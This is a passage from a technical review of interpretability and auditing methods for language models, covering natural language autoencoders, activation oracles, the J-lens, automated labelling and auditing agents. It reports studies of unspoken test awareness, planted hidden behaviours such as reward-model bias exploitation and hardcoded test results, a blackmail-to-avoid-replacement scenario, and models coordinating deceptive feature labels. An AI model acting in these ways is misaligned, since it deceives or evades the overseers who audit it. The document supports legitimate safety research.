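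Longer training can make an NLA less useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran several tests on NLAs for Qwen3-8B during training. Every score rose over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing which of three historical periods a text came from and which method the model had used on a maths problem. A team therefore needs tests that resemble the NLA's intended use to decide when to stop training.

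### Which claims hold up

NLAs confabulate, meaning they make specific claims that are false or have no basis in the activation. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and check them against the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* reports that in this test, 64% of claims about the theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most false claims were at least related to the subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention.

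In the same test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the last ten tokens of each text and found that true claims recurred more often across neighbouring tokens. They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average, but the results for single claims were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

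They also tested whether the verbaliser was passing information through its choice or order of words. If it were, rewriting a description without changing its meaning should ruin the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French all reduced the FVE only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the wording. These tests would not reveal a code made of false meanings, such as the swap of "honest" and "deceptive", because a paraphrase or a French translation would preserve the swap.

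A reconstructor that was not trained with the verbaliser provides a better test for such private conventions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses such a reconstructor, and Denamganaï applied the same test to two public NLAs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor matched descriptions to true accounts as well as the original one did. For Gemma 3 12B, the original reconstructor did better on some tests, which suggests that it and the verbaliser had developed private conventions. A team that trains an NLA could run the same check on each new version.

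Developers can also reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 raise the reward for claims it could confirm from the text and lower it for claims it could refute. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims, mainly because they became vague. Using the reward only for 50 steps at the end of training substantially improved accuracy and made the descriptions only slightly vaguer.

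All these tests cover claims about the text, which a reader can check without an NLA. Auditors are more interested in claims about the model's reasoning, but nobody has known correct answers to check those against. The error rate for claims about reasoning is unknown, and it could be higher or lower than the rates for claims about the text, which were 36% for themes and 76% for details.

### Asking questions with activation oracles

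An activation oracle answers a question about an activation, such as whether the model is aware of being tested. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model. The question contains placeholder tokens, and after the second layer the software adds the activation $v$ to the vector $h_i$ at a placeholder, scaled to the same length:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

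Training uses about a million examples with known answers, without a reconstructor. The examples are questions about a hidden system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activation.

The oracles could extract some information that the text did not contain. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested them on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool.

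The answers depend on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording questions moved the scores by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Asking "Why did the assistant answer with this?" gave different results from asking whether the assistant had acted out of ethical concern. The oracles also made confident errors, such as when one gave a false explanation about memorable brand names for a conversation on bypassing electronic locks. The simple training recipe, with its one narrow set of questions, probably made both problems worse.

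A leading question makes errors harder to notice. If an analyst asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer without reading anything from the activation. An NLA gets no such cue, so an unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence, but it may never mention the property the analyst wants to know about. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks the oracle to choose between "evaluation" and "deployment" in both orders and averages the results, which corrects for bias from the order of the options but not from other changes of wording.

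A harder problem is text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activation and answers from that. Jakkli and colleagues (2026) built a test to rule this out in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They collected neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that a model had written both for complete maths problems and for problems with a missing number. The model's state should have differed between the two kinds of problem even though the words were the same. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. When they asked it to predict the answer to a sum before the model gave one, its answers included "10" and "12" for every problem, even one whose answer was −8,369.

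Jakkli and colleagues also classed 49.4% of the answers in another test as vague or generic. The oracles did detect a slight push towards talking like a pirate before it showed in the model's writing, so they were not relying on the text alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes changes that include writing better training questions and using activations from several layers and tokens at once.

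### The J-lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text, and works without a second language model. Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens first corrects for what the remaining layers typically do.

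To calculate the correction, researchers measure how a tiny change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would change the final layer's vectors at that token and every later one. The result is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. They average it over tokens and over 1,000 prompts, and then use the average in place of the remaining layers:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\;s\ge t}{\mathrm{average}}\;\frac{\partial y_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

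Here $y_s$ is the final layer's vector at token $s$, and $W_U$ converts such a vector into token scores. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the words that the activation tends to promote across prompts.

Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* illustrates why later tokens matter. A model that reads "Michael Jordan" immediately retrieves the idea of basketball, although "basketball" is rarely the next word. The logit lens detects words the model is about to write, so it can easily miss that idea. In Anthropic's comparison, versions of the J-lens limited to a single token did only slightly better than the logit lens.

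When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. In safety tests the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", and suppressing these representations could make the model behave badly in ways it otherwise had not. The paper argues that such words belong to a small working memory that many parts of the model can read and write, similar to the "global workspace" in some theories of human consciousness. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

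Nanda, who reviewed the work at Anthropic's request, replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. He reports that the J-lens seems to work well with only ten prompts of 128 tokens, which requires ten backward passes for each number in the residual stream. For a model as wide as Kimi K2, that is 71,680 passes over about 9 million tokens, far fewer than the 3 billion tokens in Goodfire's harvest. He expects the J-lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also to miss important things and give many false positives.

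Each item in the lens's list is a single token, but many concepts need several. The output is also unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Because the lens is a fixed calculation, it cannot invent an explanation for the words it lists, as an NLA can. The analyst has to interpret them, and a list such as "reward" and "bias" is easy to misinterpret.

### Measuring unspoken awareness of tests

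The most systematic use of NLAs so far is to measure evaluation awareness that a model does not express. From each transcript of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens in the model's responses. The NLA described the activation at each token, and a language model graded every description for signs that Claude had recognised a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions was graded positive. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

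By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai and 4% for Anthropic's internal coding sessions, but the 4% came from two transcripts out of 50, both about designing evaluations.

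Nobody can directly observe whether the model thought a situation was a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations in that experiment, although several of the differences were within the noise.

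These results support using the measure for comparisons, but the percentages are not estimates of how often the model recognises a test, or of how sure it is. They depend heavily on the number of tokens sampled. If each description independently has a chance $p$ of being positive, the share of transcripts counted as aware is

$$1-(1-p)^{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of descriptions. A result of 16% with 50 tokens corresponds to $p \approx 0.35\%$. The same model would score about 3% with 10 tokens and 50% with 200. Neighbouring tokens are not really independent, but the figure would still rise with the number of tokens.

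Even with 97% agreement, the grader's errors could greatly inflate the share of transcripts counted as aware. By the same formula, a grader that wrongly flagged just 1% of descriptions would count about 40% of transcripts as aware. The low figure for Claude.ai shows that such errors are much rarer in ordinary conversations, but they could be more common on benchmarks, whose format resembles an exam. The grader also counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness (GPQA is a science benchmark). A model could recognize a benchmark-style question without inferring that it is currently being tested, so some of the 26% on SWE-bench Verified may reflect recognition of the format.

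The measure can also underestimate how often a model suspects a test. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, Claude voiced suspicion of a test more often than the NLA indicated it. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and a sample of 50 random tokens often missed the short passage where Claude mentioned its suspicion. But even the descriptions from tokens right next to that passage did not express awareness. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model has not recognised a test.

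Describing every token in a long transcript would take too much compute, but an NLA can describe the average activation over a run of tokens. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging made it easier to detect that a model had invented information, as long as the run was no longer than the invented passage. Averaging also made a secret word harder to find, because the signs of the word were concentrated at a single token. The best run length therefore depends on what an auditor is looking for, which the auditor may not know.

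### Reading the activation or guessing

The main objection to verbalisers is that they may infer more than the activation contains. Because a verbaliser is as capable as the model it describes, it might recover the rough topic of a conversation from one activation, infer what a model would probably be thinking, and report that guess as if it were read from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but suggest that a verbaliser should be less able to add inferences than a model that rereads the transcript, because it sees only one activation. They call this speculation. They recommend NLAs mainly for generating hypotheses and checking them with other methods, as they did with the calculator that returned 492.

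An earlier study, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), found that a language model given only the original text could match verbalisers on some of the standard tests used to evaluate them. Good scores on such tests therefore do not show that a verbaliser is getting information from the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that several of the tests they used to track training have the same limitation.

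Other tests rule out guessing from the text. *Models are blind outside the J-space* describes a small experiment that used the same neutral text throughout and added a concept directly to the activation. The NLA named the concept 46% of the time, and never named it when it had not been added. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's normal activations from those of versions trained to conceal a secret word. The NLA's descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of these versions. These results show that NLAs read some information from activations, but an injected concept or a trained-in secret may be easier to read than a step in ordinary reasoning.

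Hu and Greenblatt tested NLAs on ordinary reasoning in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (2026). They had open models answer competition maths problems without writing out any steps, and used NLAs to describe the activation just before the answer. Gemma 3 27B solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. The description looked even slightly like a chain of reasoning for 16% of those 45 problems, and for one of the 78 the model got wrong.

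They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to make up descriptions from the problem statements alone. The best of ten made-up descriptions reconstructed the activation as well as the real one did, although a single made-up description was usually worse. The reconstruction score therefore could not show that the real descriptions contained anything beyond a good guess.

Part of the reason is that the differences between maths problems are small compared with the NLA's errors. Suppose an NLA has an average squared error of 0.3 on text whose activations have a variance of 1, which gives an FVE of 0.7. If activations for a set of similar problems have a variance of only 0.2, the same error gives an FVE of −0.5, which is worse than always predicting the average activation. When Hu and Greenblatt changed only the price in one problem, all three NLAs they tested did worse than predicting the average. The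 NLA for Gemma still captured some of the change, but none was precise enough to reproduce the numbers in a calculation reliably.

Denamganaï measured how much a reader can learn from the descriptions. For each of about 95 real conversations per model, a language model wrote a true account and several false ones that differed from it in one or two claims. A judge then ranked the accounts using either the NLA's description or the transcript. Gains are measured against a judge given the wrong evidence, as a percentage of the largest possible improvement. If that judge scored 30 out of 100, a gain of 12% would mean a score of about 38. Judges with the right description gained 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B, while judges with the transcript gained 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58%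 to 74% for Qwen.

Reading the transcript will always be a better way to find out what it contains than reading an NLA's description. An NLA could be more useful for questions the transcript cannot answer, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. Denamganaï tested this by running the models again without the hint to see whether it had mattered. A linear probe could tell this from the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned it, and judges who read them learned little. Bazzani and Mossing got no improvement on a similar test from longer training or better NLA designs, and suggest that the activations may contain little information of this kind. But the probe's success indicates that the activations in Denamganaï's two models did contain the information and the descriptions left it out.

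Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for the causes of natural behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only one of 30. They collected many such experiments and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The agent was no more accurate with access to an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder than with the transcript alone. The NLA's output usually mentioned both the feature that mattered and the behaviour, but it stated a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

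This weakness affects the evaluation-awareness figures too. The verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 is a version of the same model, so it can presumably recognise SWE-bench from a rough idea of the text. Making the prompts more realistic would lower the score whether the recognition came from the model or the verbaliser. The steering experiment is better evidence because it changed the activations directly, but it shows only that an NLA can detect awareness that researchers have added. A useful control would give an ordinary copy of Claude the text around each sampled token, without the activation, and ask it to write a description in the same style. If those descriptions mentioned a test as often as the NLA's do, the NLA's score would be no evidence of what the model had recognised.

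## Automating the analyst's work

Nearly every method so far leaves a person to decide what to examine and what the output means. This is slow, because an expert can spend hours on one circuit and a dictionary can have millions of features. Researchers have therefore given a growing share of this work to language models, which do some steps much better than others.

| Step | What software can do | Remaining problems |
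|---|---|---|
| Propose a hypothesis | Strong agents usually propose explanations that fit what they have observed | They often miss the right one when many are possible |
| Choose a tool | Agents choose from a set that people provide | They leave useful tools unused |
| Run it | Agents write and run the code | In one benchmark, 7% to 48% of code runs failed, depending on the model |
| Label the result | Models can label whole dictionaries | The scores of individual labels are unstable |
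| Check it | Agents can design and run causal tests | Many tests are incomplete, and some agents skip them |
| Report | Agents write the report and another model grades it | People check only a small sample of the grades |

### Labelling features

Labelling is the most automated step of the analyst's work. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces automated labelling to 2023, when OpenAI researchers had a language model write explanations of single neurons. Other researchers later applied the idea to the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

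1. Run the model on a large collection of text and save excerpts that activate the feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples, plus five from each quarter of the feature's range, so that the label also has to fit weaker activations.
2. Show the excerpts to a language model, called the explainer, which writes a one-sentence label.
3. Show the label and some new excerpts to another model, called the scorer, which predicts which of them activate the feature. The label's score depends on how often the scorer is right.

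Suppose a feature responds to days of the week, but the explainer labels it "words about time". The scorer rates how likely each new excerpt is to activate the feature.

| New excerpt | Does it activate the feature? | Scorer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "due on Tuesday" | Yes | 0.9 |
| "closed on Sundays" | Yes | 0.8 |
| "Black Friday sales" | Yes | 0.4 |
| A football report | No | 0.6 |
| A recipe | No | 0.2 |
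| A line of code | No | 0.1 |

Pairing each excerpt that activates the feature with each one that does not gives nine pairs. The scorer ranks eight of them correctly, so the label's AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. If the last three excerpts are replaced with ones that mention March, noon and a decade, and the scorer gives these 0.85, 0.7 and 0.3, it ranks only six pairs correctly and the AUROC falls to 0.67. The label was already too broad, but the first comparison was too easy to show it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore includes up to 50 harder excerpts, on which a similar feature is active but the one under test is not.

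Studies seldom report what labelling costs per feature, but this protocol allows a rough estimate. The explainer reads up to 30 excerpts and the scorer up to 150, each with up to 33 tokens, for a total of up to about 6,000 tokens per feature, excluding instructions. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, labelling would cost about 0.6 cents for one feature, $100 for a dictionary of 16,384 features, and $71,000 for the 12 million working features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. Querying the scorer separately for each excerpt would cost several times more, because it would have to reread the label and instructions each time. A large company can afford any of these sums, so the quality of the labels is a bigger concern than their price.

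#### How stable the scores are

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether label scores stay the same when an analyst changes details that should not matter. They used about 250 features per experiment from two models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, and four kinds of score. Detection resembles the example above. In simulation, the method from OpenAI's 2023 work, the scorer predicts how active the feature is at every token. Fuzzing is the marked-token test that Heap and colleagues used on random models. Purity measures whether only the labelled concept activates the feature strongly.

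Average scores looked steady. Across four collections of text, the mean detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, where 0.5 is chance. The scores of individual features were much less stable. The researchers measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

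Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score when the analyst repeats the procedure. An ICC of 1 means that each feature's score stays the same on every repeat, and van der Ben and colleagues call anything below 0.5 poor. When they drew a new random sample of activating examples, the ICC for detection was 0.18 for Pythia and 0.07 for Apertus. Rewording the label had much less effect, with ICCs of 0.82 and 0.93. Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, including rewording.

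For three of the four scores, the top ten features in one sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. A team that sorts a dictionary by score and studies the top ten may therefore be studying features chosen almost at random. Testing each label on more examples should reduce this noise but would require more computation. Noise also affects comparisons between dictionaries. For Pythia's simulation scores, the choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the dictionary's design for less than 7%.

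#### Why a label fails

A low score can result from a mistake by the explainer or a fault in the dictionary, but it does not show which. Kim and colleagues separate the two. The explainer may miss a surface pattern, such as a shared suffix, or a shared context, such as a topic or tone, and a better prompt might fix either mistake. But if a feature activates on unrelated excerpts, no label can describe it well, and the team has to discard the feature or retrain the dictionary.

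The hardest fault to notice is an arbitrary split, in which two features each respond to some mathematical terms, with no clear difference between the two sets of terms. Both features can look sensible and score well when tested separately. An auditor who watches only one would miss many cases and could not tell this from its label or score.

Kim and colleagues' system looks for such faults by comparing similar features side by side, along with labels from three explainers and scores from three tests. A person then judges the cases that the software selects, and a classifier extends those judgments to the other features. Nobody has to read all 16,384 features, but the method assumes that features with similar profiles have the same fault.

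### Finding and explaining circuits

Software can also find the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. An early program, ACDC, goes through the model's connections one at a time, replaces each connection's value with its value from a comparison prompt, and removes the connection if the output barely changes. A model with 30,000 connections takes about 30,000 runs.

A later method, edge attribution patching, estimates all the effects at once. With prompts A and B and the measure $m$ from the earlier patching example, the estimated effect of the connection from part $u$ to part $v$ is

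$$\Delta m_{u\to v} \approx \big(a_u^{B}-a_u^{A}\big)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}$$

where $a_u^A$ and $a_u^B$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts, and $x_v$ is the input to $v$ on prompt A. Running the model once on each prompt and calculating the derivatives once gives an estimate for every connection. The estimate is poor if the effect of a small change is a bad guide to the effect of a large one. A refined version therefore averages the derivative over several points between the two prompts.

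People still choose the behaviour, the prompts, the measure and how many connections to keep. They also usually have to explain what each part of the circuit does, and they have to do the same for graphs made of features.

#### An agent that explains circuits

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* presents HyVE, an agent that automates the explanation of circuits. For each part of a circuit, HyVE observes the activations, proposes a role, and writes code for an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again, with at most three attempts in total. The researchers ran it with four language models on the 84 labelled InterpBench circuits.

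The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assigned 79% of the parts to the correct one of five categories, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly described the whole circuit's task in 83% of cases. The agents were better at proposing explanations than at checking them. On a scale from 0 to 2, people gave the three strongest models an average of 1.94 for proposing explanations that fitted the observations, but only 1.24 to 1.71 for designing tests that could properly support or refute those explanations. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its code runs succeeded.

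The researchers also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE did, but it ran a causal test in only 15 cases. In four others, it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. A benchmark based only on these task descriptions would have given the two agents equal scores, even though Claude Code often had no evidence about the mechanism.

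In a case study on an addition circuit in Llama 3 8B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of ten parts correctly and GPT-5.4 explained six. Gemini 3.1 Pro explained only one, though it had written the best descriptions of the small circuits. It often treated a part as a cause of the answer because the part's activity correlated with the answer. Ten parts of one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the result suggests that success on small artificial models may not carry over to ordinary ones.

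#### Rediscovering what is already published

When an agent is tested on a published circuit, its language model may have already read the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it to explain six circuits that other researchers had already analysed. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14 for each part it analysed, but its explanations matched the published ones no more consistently than those Claude wrote in a single pass from a fixed set of results.

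Claude could list the attention heads in the best-known circuit, and their roles, without running an experiment. This circuit completes sentences with the right name. Haklay and colleagues tested how much Claude relied on memory by mixing the experimental results with shuffled values. Accuracy on that circuit fell substantially once shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory could not fully replace the evidence. Below that level the effect was small, and Claude may have partly remembered the answer or still been able to detect the pattern despite the noise.

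The published answers were sometimes wrong too. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia 160M as attending to the previous token. In a test on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that correctly reported this would have lost marks for disagreeing with the published description.

### Agents that audit a whole model

An auditing agent has to carry out every step in the table, usually without knowing what kind of problem it is looking for. The model organism based on Claude Haiku 3.5, which exploits biases in its grading system, has become a standard test. Anthropic first used it in a blind game in which three of four teams of human researchers found the hidden objective.

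Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the job to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had not learned about the original game. Depending on the experiment, the agent could talk to the model it was investigating, read that model's activations with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or an SAE, and search its training data. To succeed, the agent had to find that the model had learned about the grading errors, not just list its odd habits.

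Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs when they had an NLA, and in less than 3% when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to show one of these habits and then read NLA descriptions of the reply. Some of these described the habit as a known bias of reward models, the systems that grade answers during training.

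If repeated runs were independent, ten audits with an NLA would find the cause at least once in 72% to 80% of cases. But somebody would then have to recognise the one or two correct reports out of ten. This is easier for researchers who planted the flaw than for a developer who doesn't know whether there is one.

NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. Agents did even better when they could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents about the biases. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, so an NLA did not help them. Agents with access to all the data mostly searched data from later stages, apparently because they expected the problem to come from there. SAEs did not reliably help in any of these set-ups, and NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits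 that agents found.

The success rates also depend on the grader. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric from earlier work, to which the researchers had added a clause that gave credit for evidence from the model's internals. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until Claude agreed with them. Grader errors can easily inflate a low success rate. If $s$ is the true rate, $m$ the share of successful reports that the grader rejects and $a$ the share of failed reports that it accepts, the measured rate is

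$$s(1-m)+(1-s)\,a$$

If the true success rate were 3%, and the grader wrongly accepted 10% of failed reports and wrongly rejected 10% of successful ones, the measured rate would be 12.4%, close to the published figure. Agents without an NLA scored below 3%, so the grader cannot have accepted 10% of failed reports in general. It could still have made more errors on NLA reports, which are more likely to mention reward-model bias without establishing that the model knows about it. Agreement on 22 reports is too little evidence to rule this out. The researchers used those reports to adjust the rubric, and even if they hadn't, a perfect match would be compatible with an error rate of up to 13%. Grading the successful NLA reports by hand would take little work and be a much stronger check.

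### Tools that work alone but do not help an agent

Tests on one model organism cannot show which tools are useful in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all 56 not to confess, using a stricter method for half.

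An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set. Every set let the agent chat with the model, and most added one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent made ten guesses, and another model counted the audit as a success if any of them was right.

| Added tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
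| User sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the model's reply. None of these techniques requires access to the model's activations.

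Tools that read or change activations helped mainly on models that had learned about their flaws from documents and had the milder training against confession. On those models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points. This strengthens the earlier doubt about the Claude Haiku 3.5 variant, which had also learned about its flaw from documents.

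Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it the tool-to-agent gap. One reason they give is that agents may hardly use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. Another is that a noisy tool may distract them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them, and often tested ideas from the summaries. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, so agents followed false leads.

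Even when the evidence is good, the agent may draw the wrong conclusion from it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. An SAE produced relevant features, including one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. SAEs did help with a model biased against AI regulation. The agent succeeded in eight of 16 runs with an SAE and one of 16 without. Activation oracles did better, with 14 successes, and two tools that need no access to activations reached 15.

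Blasi Núñez and colleagues saw a similar distraction when an agent read NLA descriptions of the differences between a model and its fine-tuned version. The agent treated recurring stock phrases as the main finding and rarely included the misaligned behaviour in its conclusion.

A tool's value also depends on how capable the auditor is. Bazzani and Mossing asked the small model Qwen3-8B to infer the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. It usually did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, which left less room for an NLA to improve accuracy. A developer should therefore test a tool with the auditor that will use it, and repeat the test when switching to a stronger auditor.

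All 56 AuditBench models have a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often an agent would report one in a model that has none. Allowing ten guesses also favours agents that make many guesses, and in a real audit somebody would have to investigate each one.

### Automated search for better probes

Automation is easier when a program can calculate whether an attempt succeeded. Kramár and colleagues also tried designing their Gemini probes with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the versions that score best. The search covered about 2,500 probe designs and closed about half the gap to the best probe. Nobody had to interpret the designs during the search, because each design's score was its error on labelled prompts.

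Automation works best where success is a single number, but people still have to choose that number. Here they must decide how many missed attacks are worth one false alarm, and the search can only be as good as that decision. In a large search, the winning design may also have scored well partly by luck. If 2,500 designs were equally good and the measured error varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the best one would look about one point better than it really was. A team therefore has to measure the winner again on examples that the search never used.

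### When models grade models

Feature labels, circuit explanations and audit reports have no such automatic measure of success. A language model usually grades them, often after another language model has written them. The grader may be careless, and it may also make the same mistakes as the writer.

The evidence on carelessness is fairly encouraging when the right answer is known. In the HyVE study, two people graded 68 descriptions of circuit parts and agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The kappa between the model graders and the people was 0.76 for these descriptions and 0.80 for descriptions of the whole task. The researchers used two model graders and kept the lower score, which reduces the effect of a model favouring its own work.

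Agreement between models is weaker evidence when nobody knows the right answer. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rated the coherence of 75 features, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74. This suggests that they judged coherence in similar ways, but both could have been wrong about the same features. Memorization can cause such shared errors. Haklay and colleagues found that GPT-5, which graded their agent, also showed signs of having memorized the best-known circuit. The agent and its grader could therefore have agreed because both had memorized the published account, whatever the experiments showed.

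Errors that the grader shares with the labeler are worse than ordinary ones because the grader is more likely to accept them. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, and the grader accepts 95% of correct labels and 10% of wrong ones. It accepts 78% of all labels, and about 3% of those are wrong. Now suppose the grader shares the misunderstanding behind half of the wrong labels and accepts all of those. It accepts 87% of all labels, which looks like an improvement, but about 13% of the accepted labels are wrong.

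The models might even mislabel features on purpose. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive feature labels, which is a risk if a developer uses one version of a model to audit another.

Using different models helps somewhat. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a Qwen model and a Mistral model each write labels and test the other's. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Causal tests provide better evidence because the result comes from the model under study. People can also check a random sample of the labels the grader accepted. In the example above, a sample of 100 would contain about three wrong labels if the errors were independent and about 13 if they were shared, a difference large enough to tell the two cases apart in most samples.

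## Interpretability in release audits, training and incident investigations

Benchmarks show what an auditor can find when flaws have been planted, but developers also have to examine models whose flaws are unknown. Most of the detailed public accounts of using interpretability tools for this come from Anthropic, and the table applies the four conditions of routine use to Anthropic's practice.

| Use | Repeatable | Known error rate | Affordable at the needed volume | Feeds a decision |
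|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release audits | Yes, for the scores given to recent models | No | Yes | Yes, the risk assessment |
| Reading training transcripts | In part | No | For a selection | Sometimes |
| Investigating incidents | In part | No | Yes | Adds little to other evidence so far |
| Monitors in production | Yes | Too unreliable to be the main defence | Yes | If a flag triggers a response |

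### Audits before release

Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed how a reassuring test result could be interpreted. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the experiment, drawing on the model's system card, the report on its tests that Anthropic published at release. The researchers ran 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. It never did, but in over 80% of them it said it suspected a test. They then made steering vectors, some as simple as the difference between activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". When they steered the model away from the idea of fiction, it mentioned tests less often, and with some vectors it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of runs.

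Random vectors had neither effect, so the misbehaviour was not just a result of disturbing the activations. But most settings gave rates between 0% and 5%, and if ten settings each had a true rate of 4% and were run 100 times, the highest measured rate would be about 7% by chance. For the release, the more useful comparison was with the model's predecessor, which had misbehaved in about 11% of cases. No steered result was higher than that. The steering therefore made the 0% result less reassuring but gave no reason to hold the model back.

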